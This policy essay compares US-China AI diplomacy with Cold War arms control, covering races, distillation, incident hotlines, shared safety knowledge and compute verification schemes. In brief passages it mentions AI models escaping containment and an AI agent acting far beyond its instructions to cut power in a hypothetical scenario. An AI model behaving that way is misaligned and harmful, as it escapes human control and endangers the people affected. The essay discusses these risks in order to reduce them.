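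Vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States was already vulnerable to Soviet retaliation in 1962, six years before the treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives more weight to the fear of new nuclear states. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more countries, including West Germany, might have the bomb by 1973. Serious negotiations started in 1965 but made little progress until Washington shelved a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a share of control over nuclear weapons.

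The treaty also left the Soviet Union free to catch up, because it mainly restricted other countries. An agreement to keep dangerous AI models away from third parties would have some of the same appeal for China, but China would give up more than the Soviet Union did. Several Chinese developers win users abroad by publishing models that anyone can download, while the Soviet Union was not trying to build a market for nuclear weapons.

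### Why the leader might refuse

Ferguson accepts that Moscow waited for parity, but he thinks the danger of an American attack should lead China to bargain while it is still behind. He thinks China has more to fear than Stalin did, because today's American leaders show less restraint than Truman did when only the United States had the bomb.

A government that is behind can bargain for limits or hurry to catch up, and Stalin chose to catch up. The choice depends partly on how long catching up will take. If Chinese leaders expect to match American models within a year, they may prefer to live with the danger until then. They would have more reason to bargain if the gap were growing.

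If America's lead in AI grew, however, Washington would have less reason to offer China anything. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary government review of new AI models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June. Since he hesitated over even a voluntary review at home to protect that lead, he is unlikely to give it up in a deal with China.

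Leaders have still accepted limits when they expected their advantage to shrink. Bush and Conant's warning that other countries would catch up was part of the case for sharing atomic control. In 1972 the United States let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers, partly because the Soviets were building new ones and the United States was not, so Washington gave up little by agreeing to a freeze. An American president who thought China was about to catch up in AI might make the same calculation.

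Dodge and Hochberg think a freeze would be a mistake. They argue that China wants to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. That would work only if China could break the limits undetected. A freeze that both countries obeyed would keep China behind, and Moscow rejected a freeze in 1964 because it would have kept the Soviet Union behind. American sceptics fear that a freeze would end their country's lead, while Beijing would have reason to fear that it would make that lead permanent. Better verification would ease the American fear but not the Chinese one.

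Washington could address the Chinese objection by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar trade, offering countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The pact enforces itself when both states do better by keeping it than by breaking it. If leadership is a valuable prize, though, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between the states is neither too wide nor too narrow. A state just behind the leader might prefer to try to overtake it, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share anything.

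### How far behind China is

Chinese models are months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, an American model always led that index, and the best Chinese model trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap has not widened much. Epoch AI found that between January and May the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure is not specific to China, but many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Stanford's latest AI Index put the leading American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That percentage is hard to interpret because the last few points on a test can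 be much harder to gain than the rest.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reopened the argument over how close China was to the United States. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, but an independent index ranked K3 third, behind those two models. Developers in both countries have released stronger models since then.

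The gap in computing power is much larger. By Colin Kahl's figures from January 2026, American firms had about seven times as much as Chinese firms. Kahl served in the administration that introduced the chip export controls, so he has some interest in showing that they worked. Anthropic's higher figure, 11 to 1, is a forecast of the advantage the United States could have if it tightened the controls. Ferguson wrongly treats it as the present ratio. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it gains if Washington believes the forecast. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China.

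So China is like the Soviet Union of 1963 in computing power, but closer to the Soviet Union of 1972 in the quality of its released models. China may therefore feel strong enough to discuss limits on what models can do but still reject limits on chips. An equal cap on chips might suit China if it were set well above the number China has now, because China could keep adding chips while the United States had to stop.

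### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is one explanation for how China stays so close with so much less computing power. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its models by distilling American ones, although American developers forbid it. They accuse China of using American models to build its own, then giving its models away to damage American companies' business. Anthropic calls such distillation illicit, and in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

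Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

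If the American official is right, China's position is weaker than its test scores suggest. A company that learns mainly from a rival's models can stay close behind but will struggle to overtake it, and could lose ground if the rival stopped releasing its best models. If American companies stopped releasing ever more advanced models to the public, as Ferguson proposes, fewer criminals would get hold of them. But Chinese developers would also have less to learn from, and Beijing might see the safety measure as a way to keep China behind.

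### Why AI parity is harder to judge

Moscow and Washington could count each other's missile silos from space. Even the first Soviet bomb test was detected within days, when an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it. An advance in AI may leave no such trace. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Each side could therefore think it was ahead.

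Published comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. While Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, for example, the best American system was better than anything the public could test. China could have hidden systems too. So a treaty based on released models might seem fair to both governments when they sign it but turn out to favour one of them.

The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. The superpowers took two and a half years to negotiate SALT I, and their arsenals did not change beyond recognition in that time. AI negotiations that took as long would span several generations of models, so negotiators would have to agree on both the limits and a rule for updating them.

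A small lead could also grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, which is ten times the normal pace. If the leader reached that speed first, a seven-month head start would equal 70 months of progress at the old rate, or almost six years. But the advantage might not last, because espionage, published research and distillation could help the other country speed up soon afterwards.

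Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops helping. The superpowers could accept unequal numbers of missiles in 1972 because neither could win a war with its extra ones. If a better AI system always brings some advantage, rough equality will reassure the United States and China less than it reassured the superpowers.

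### Whether a close race is more dangerous

Parity might make a treaty easier to sign but also make an accident more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this with a model of two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the weaker one may catch up. In every round, each state can wait, deploy a powerful version of the technology, or deploy a safer version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

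Hatz summarises the result as a warning about closely matched competitors, but it depends on how hostile the two states are and how capable the weaker one is:

- If the hostility is only moderate, or the weaker state is too far behind to have much chance, it does not gamble. The danger rises if it catches up, because it then has a race worth winning.
- If the hostility is intense and the weaker state is not far behind, it cuts corners to get ahead. The danger falls if it catches up.

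Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and two who are level may not risk getting caught cheating. A runner who is slightly behind is more worrying, because they can win only by taking a short cut.

A July 2026 laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found similar behaviour in people. Participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous move. They were not running governments, and an experiment cannot recreate the fear of losing a war, but the result suggests that the pressure on the weaker side is not just a product of the model's assumptions.

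Learning the true size of the gap can also change how much risk each side takes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. Openness tends to reduce the danger overall, but it helps least when the rivals are level and a small lead is likely to decide the race.

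China is a few months behind and plainly capable, so the outcome in the Stafford model depends on how hostile the two countries are. If each would see the other's victory as a catastrophe, as Dodge and Hochberg come close to saying, keeping China slightly behind is the most dangerous policy. If the hostility is milder, as Kahl believes, China's present lag is safer than parity would be, and Washington has a reason to reach an agreement before China catches up. Ferguson's timetable for talks therefore makes most sense if the rivalry is less bitter than he thinks it is.

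## Hotlines, incident rules and shared safety technology

Hotlines and incident rules require less of the weaker side than a cap does. The United States and the Soviet Union used theirs even when their allies were at war. The United States and China have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998, but Beijing has suspended meetings under it when relations have worsened.

### How the superpowers used their channels

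The first hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other could study the text before replying, which made a hasty misunderstanding less likely.

Kosygin used the hotline on 5 June 1967, hours after Israel attacked Egypt, to say that Moscow would work for a ceasefire. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. American carrier aircraft took off towards the ship, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an attack on Egypt. On 10 June Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria. Johnson answered that he was pressing Israel to stop, and moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

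The hotline was less central in the 1973 war. Brezhnev used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, but his most alarming message, that Soviet troops might go to Egypt alone if the Americans would not join them, came through the Soviet ambassador. The United States then raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without telling Moscow first. Both governments could use the hotline to explain a dangerous move, but neither had to.

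The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked through routine annual meetings, where American and Soviet admirals reviewed the past year's dangerous encounters, often with photographs and film. They kept the talks private and mostly left diplomats out. By one common count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although the 1985 review was delayed because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany. The agreement did not settle where ships could sail, and in February 1988 two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

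The risk reduction centres, which opened in 1988, handle even more routine messages. Their staff send notices in set formats around the clock, so each side knows that the equipment works and that somebody will read the message. War on the Rocks reports that the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013, and that President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The 2016 warning is probably the closest precedent for an AI channel, since the complaint concerned software and Moscow denied responsibility.

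### The US-China record

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 commits the American and Chinese militaries to hold talks on safety at sea and in the air. It did not include rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The two sides set those rules in non-binding understandings in 2014 and 2015.

The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. For about 12 hours the American ambassador could not get a senior Chinese official to speak to him. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. Ordinary diplomacy ended the crisis. The maritime agreement helped only afterwards, when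 officers met to discuss how to avoid another collision.

China had also gone silent in May 1999, when President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for a week after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Chinese officials may stay silent because they are angry, but also because nobody wants to speak before the Party's leaders have agreed on a position. A better phone line would not remove the second reason.

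China has also broken off contact deliberately. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime meetings, calls between regional commanders and talks on defence policy. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon the following February, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The maritime working group met again in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts.

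Military contacts were much better in 2026. Global Times (2026) reports that the maritime group met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where officers reviewed how both sides had followed the encounter rules that year. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In September the general in charge of Chinese forces facing Taiwan met the American commander for the Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries have not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it.

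The Soviet navy kept meeting with the US Navy through the worst years of the early 1980s. China has not yet shown that it would do the same during a crisis over Taiwan, when the meetings would matter most.

### Why Beijing distrusts safety rules

Chinese officials have long objected that rules for close encounters make it safer for American forces to operate near China. American officials recall them comparing such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. If American pilots know that a Chinese fighter will keep its distance, they can fly more surveillance missions along the coast. Beijing would rather they stayed away, and some danger helps discourage them.

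Washington replies that international law allows the flights and that an accident would hurt both countries. That is a good argument for having rules, but it doesn't address the Chinese complaint about who benefits from them. American forces operate off China's coast far more often than Chinese forces do off America's. The question of who benefits caused less trouble between the US and the Soviet Union because their navies followed each other around the Mediterranean and the Atlantic, so both gained from safer encounters.

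Chinese views vary. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited the 1972 naval agreement as inspiration for confidence-building measures that would include AI, according to South China Morning Post's *US and China can show world leadership by safeguarding military AI*.

The objection could resurface over AI. If American agencies use AI agents to probe Chinese networks, an incident channel would let Washington call any damage an accident and apologise. Beijing might then see the channel as cover for more probing. American officials could have the same suspicion about Chinese agents. The two countries are more evenly matched here than at sea, because each spies on the other's networks and builds capable agents, so an AI channel might be easier to accept than rules for surveillance flights.

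Governments can also misread each other's signals when both mean well. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation in the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines as a sign of restraint. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack. A message explaining the move might have helped if the Chinese team had believed it.

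### From the Geneva talks to the 2026 dialogue

The two governments had already tried an AI dialogue. Biden and Xi agreed to it in November 2023, but by late April 2024 officials had made little progress in defining it, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. Diplomats and technology officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They never held a second round. The human-control statement on nuclear weapons, issued in November 2024, came from the two presidents rather than from this dialogue.

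Trump and Xi restarted the effort in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This time trade negotiators led the talks, which Fudan University attributes to the trade teams already meeting often. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

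On 18 September, two days before the New York talks began, CNN published a story about a near miss that spring. According to a summary by Huxiu, a Chinese technology and business site, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reviewed the claim and found it baseless. Neither government has linked the story to the talks. An incident channel would probably not have prevented the boarding, as the senior analyst's review did, because the Americans believed the claim and would have been unlikely to warn Beijing.

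After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own account:

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "can continue" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and to prevent misuse and abuse together |
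| Human control | Not in the passage on the dialogue | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed, in a separate list of outcomes |

The dispute over the name is harmless unless somebody later argues that the agreement covers only superintelligence. The other differences matter more. The two governments have a shared task in the Chinese text but only talk in the American one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The day the article appeared, China's foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

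Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that nobody has said what each side would have to tell the other. The United States originally proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough for an alert, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

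It is unclear whether officials held the exchange promised by November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had scheduled it for 27 November, but by 5 December neither appears to have announced that it took place or published a result. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue, and by his account Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human control there.

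There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. In mid-November nobody had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu noted in September that no Chinese office had publicly taken responsibility for China's end of the channel. The delay is not yet alarming, but it is already longer than in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union announced their hotline in June and had it running by the end of August.

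War on the Rocks argues that the dialogue and channel in the September agreement could reduce the risk of accidental war if the negotiators keep them narrow, even though they come with no enforcement. It warns that holding meetings can become a purpose in itself, and that governments find such measures easy to drop, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing military information with other European states. It finds some grounds for optimism in the Cold War record but expects features peculiar to AI to limit how well the record applies. It also notes, in discussing arms control, that governments are reluctant to disclose what their AI can do. An incident channel would face the same reluctance, because a useful warning about an escaped model has to describe what the model can do.

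The new effort has better prospects than the Geneva talks in one respect, because the trade teams have kept meeting through disputes over tariffs and chips. The September session went ahead less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and the US trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda. But the arrangement ties AI safety to trade, and China has threatened countermeasures over the November rule on rented compute. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body for AI modelled on the maritime agreement. They find that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and of practical use to both sides. The maritime talks met all three conditions and still stopped in 2022, so these conditions help but don't protect a dialogue from a crisis over Taiwan.

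Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse by non-state actors, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. That would be a sensible narrow subject, because the two governments could discuss crimes committed by others without admitting any wrongdoing of their own.

### An hour without power

Suppose an AI agent opens circuit breakers across eastern China and cuts power to 20 million people. It is running on rented servers in a third country and seems to use an American model. The agent could be part of an American military operation, controlled by a criminal with a stolen account, or acting far beyond its instructions. Chinese commanders would notice that the blackout covers several bases facing Taiwan.

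The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes what Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose for this kind of emergency. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated systems could exchange cyberattacks before anyone intervened. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* adds that the hotline would let a government say whether an act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

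In the first hour, the channel would need to carry roughly this:

1. **Minutes 0 to 10.** Beijing reports when and where the power failed and says that it has not decided who is responsible. Washington confirms that a person has read the message.
2. **Minutes 10 to 25.** Beijing sends the addresses of the servers, the account details it has found and samples of the agent's commands. Washington says whether it has ordered any operation against the grid, or that it is still checking with its own agencies.
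3. **Minutes 25 to 45.** The American developer looks for the account, suspends it and searches for other copies of the agent. Washington passes on what the developer finds.
4. **Minutes 45 to 60.** Each side says what its forces nearby are doing and whether it has switched off any automatic cyber response. They fix a time for the next message.

Beijing would have little reason to believe an American denial alone, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. Shutting the agent down would be more convincing, though not proof of innocence, because an attacker would be giving up its weapon. In 1967, by contrast, Johnson could explain an aircraft's flight and the Soviets could check his account against their radar.

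The developer can stop the agent faster than any official can, so the American end of the channel needs a way to reach each large AI company at any hour. The Chinese end needs someone on duty with permission to reply before the leadership has met, or calls will go unanswered as they did in 2001. Trade officials may be good at negotiating such a channel, but military and technical staff would have to run it.

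Messages should be sent as text in both languages, over a line that doesn't depend on the public internet or the damaged grid. Each side would also need a way to prove that its messages are genuine, because an agent able to break into a power company might forge a reassuring message from the Pentagon. The notices should leave out the exact flaw the agent used and any map of the grid, since these could help someone attack again.

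If the two sides first had to agree on whether a blackout was a serious incident, they could use up the hour arguing. A low threshold for sending a notice, with no admission of fault, would avoid that. The risk reduction centres handled missile tests this way. With regular small notices, each side would also learn whether anybody was answering.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Washington has sometimes helped a rival make dangerous technology safer. In a 2024 study, Jeffrey Ding examined why this worked better with Moscow than with Beijing. He argues that when the technology is complicated, the two governments' willingness is not enough, because engineers also have to pass on practical knowledge that doesn't fit in a manual. They can do that safely only if they trust each other to keep away from secrets.

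The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons began with a simple idea, that a weapon would not arm without a code. Pentagon official John McNaughton described the locks at a public conference in December 1962, and Soviet engineers could work out their own version. Later safety systems were deeper inside the weapon, so explaining how they worked could also reveal how the warhead worked.

American and Russian laboratories cooperated on harder problems in the 1990s, including the safe storage and transport of warheads. Their scientists had already met in 1988, when each team measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Cooperation with China broke down. When Chinese scientists asked about the locks in the 1990s, American officials did not share them because they feared giving away weapons secrets. Laboratory exchanges on guarding nuclear material, which had begun by then,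 ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

Ding's explanation fits these cases, but so does a simpler one. Russia in the 1990s was weak, short of money and friendly, and Americans feared that its weapons would go missing. They had no comparable fear about China's much smaller arsenal. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust among scientists from the effect of relations between their governments. Still, the Chinese exchanges suggest that one spying scandal can undo years of contact. That is worrying for AI because Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

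AI safety knowledge also varies in how much else it gives away:

| Knowledge to share | Benefit for safety | Risk of improving a rival's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents | Others can look for the same fault | Low, if the report leaves out the model's design |
| Ways to contain a model during tests | Fewer escapes like those of July 2026 | Low |
| Protection of models against theft | Fewer dangerous models in criminal hands | Low for AI, though it makes spying harder |
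| Methods for testing dangerous abilities | Both countries measure danger the same way | Moderate, because a test can also guide training |
| Detailed questions about making pathogens | Better checks before release | High, and the questions could help a terrorist |
| Training methods that make models obey | Less risk of losing control | High, because obedient models are also more useful |

The last row is difficult because safety work can also help develop AI. Researchers worked on training from human feedback partly to make AI safer, but it also helped turn language models into successful products. In *MAD problem*, Ding himself says that information used to monitor a model's safety is hard to separate from information that helps develop it. The article suggests that the two countries agree on how to test models but keep their results to themselves. That would protect secrets and still let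 each government know what the other considered dangerous, though neither could tell whether the other's models had passed.

Official plans are close to this. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Containment and accident reports would be even easier to start with. They are the nearest equivalents to the simple lock of 1962, because a developer can publish the principle and let others build it. If controlling a very advanced system requires months of joint work on the system itself, Ding's study gives little reason to expect that the United States and China could manage it soon.

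### Scientists who talk when governments don't

If trust matters as much as Ding argues, unofficial contact is more important than it looks. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. In 1962 some participants proposed using sealed earthquake detectors to check a test ban without many foreign inspectors. The 1963 treaty did not include them, but the proposal narrowed the disagreement over inspections. In the mid-1960s American scientists used such meetings to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would feed the arms race. Soviet leaders accepted that view a few years later. The scientists probably helped, but by then Soviet leaders were also considering the cost of their own defences and their growing missile force.

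The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest current equivalent. They began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together prominent Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It produced Sisson and Jiang's proposals, which neither government has endorsed.

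Pugwash benefited from having some members who had built the weapons they were discussing, and leading Soviet participants who had access to the Kremlin, which also decided who could attend. Several of the Chinese scientists in the AI dialogues also advise their government. But companies own the most advanced AI systems, and a professor in Beijing or Montreal may know little about what a company is training or how it tests its unreleased models. The dialogues would be more like Pugwash if the engineers who run those tests took part, which their employers would have to allow.

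## Checking compliance and controlling private developers

A government can test a hotline itself, but a limit on what each country builds is harder to trust, because a government that complies while its rival cheats will fall behind. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might continue while the United States stopped, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for monitoring data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same worry about missiles, so their first agreements limited only what they could see from space.

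### From silos to factory gates

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, whom it regarded as spies. Writing when arms talks had stalled, US Air Force colonel Shearer even suggested that Washington let Soviet inspectors in without asking Moscow to do the same.

The State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The SALT negotiators worked around the refusal by settling on "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for spy satellites, radars and listening posts. Under the Interim Agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), each side would check compliance with its own satellites, and neither would interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them.

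Satellites could count missile silos because silos took months to dig and could not move. They could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so SALT I limited silos and submarine launch tubes but not warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted more warheads to their missiles.

The INF Treaty needed closer checks because it banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside and was now assembled at the Votkinsk plant that had made the SS-20. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant and checked what came through its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, according to FAS. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that inspectors could use at Soviet bases where SS-25s had replaced SS-20s, to tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. American teams also watched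 the Soviet Union destroy its banned missiles.

Even this could not remove every doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if US officials could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A treaty can meet that standard even if small violations go undetected, but it may not if a violation could happen too quickly for a response.

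### What Soviet cheating shows

The Soviet Union's worst known arms control violation was of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Within about two years of signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union set up a new germ weapons programme, hidden behind a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat, that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts who toured several of the sites in January 1991 left convinced that the work was continuing, though their hosts denied it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

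The Krasnoyarsk radar was much easier to detect. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help to guide missile defences. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge one under construction in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, and took six years to concede that it broke the treaty. The Soviets then tore the radar down before it had ever operated.

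Some accusations were weaker. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists silos that the Soviet Union began building after SALT I had frozen the number of silos. Moscow said they were launch-control posts, and American officials accepted this after questioning Soviet officials in a joint commission.

Inspectors did not guarantee honesty either. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned. Moscow had supplied them without telling Washington. The inspectors had been visiting declared sites, and these missiles were elsewhere. INF inspections ended in 2001, and Russia later developed the 9M729, a missile that the United States judged to violate the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says that the Obama administration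 raised the issue repeatedly from 2013 and that Russia always denied the charge.

So Moscow cheated most where nobody could look. Where others could look, it cheated on a smaller scale, and Washington usually found out. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) calls Russia a "serial violator" and concludes that checks on it must be strict. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the same institute five years later, conclude that such agreements are not worth having. They also say that arms control treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about Soviet weapons, but the inspections are evidence against this. Even Senator Jon Kyl, who later voted against New START, warned in 2009 that the United States would lose a significant source of information when the previous treaty's inspections ended.

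### Why software is hard to inspect

A missile is built for one purpose, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg point out that an inspector would find the same inventory in both cases. A developer can also alter what a model does by changing its software, and satellite images of the building would not show the change.

Fujimoto and Benz add that AI has nothing comparable to the neutron detector. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but they cannot yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

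Copying is probably the hardest problem. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, the best downloadable models are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training. A government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem.

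Researchers who think verification is possible mostly accept these points and propose monitoring the hardware instead. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from only a few factories. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about ten megawatts day and night. Inspectors could count the chips, track them from the factory and measure the power they use.

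Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what large data centres are doing:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

The last three could start soon because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the first three until engineers develop them much further.

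### One scheme, step by step

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), its researchers propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It measures training by the total number of operations, the basic sums that chips perform. The scheme would work like this:

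1. Each country moves every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into data centres that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
2. Intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared chips, using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informers. Either country can ask for an inspection at short notice.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. Any plant that they cannot monitor has to close.
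4. Developers report any training run above 10²² operations, including its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve it. The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴.
5. Inspectors check that the chips are running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If they cannot tell, the data centre shuts down.
6. Officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, to uncover banned work on more efficient training.
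7. A government accused of cheating has five days to answer. Sanctions may follow and, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack on the site.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) traces several of these steps to nuclear treaties. The inspectors at chip factories, for example, are modelled partly on those at Votkinsk.

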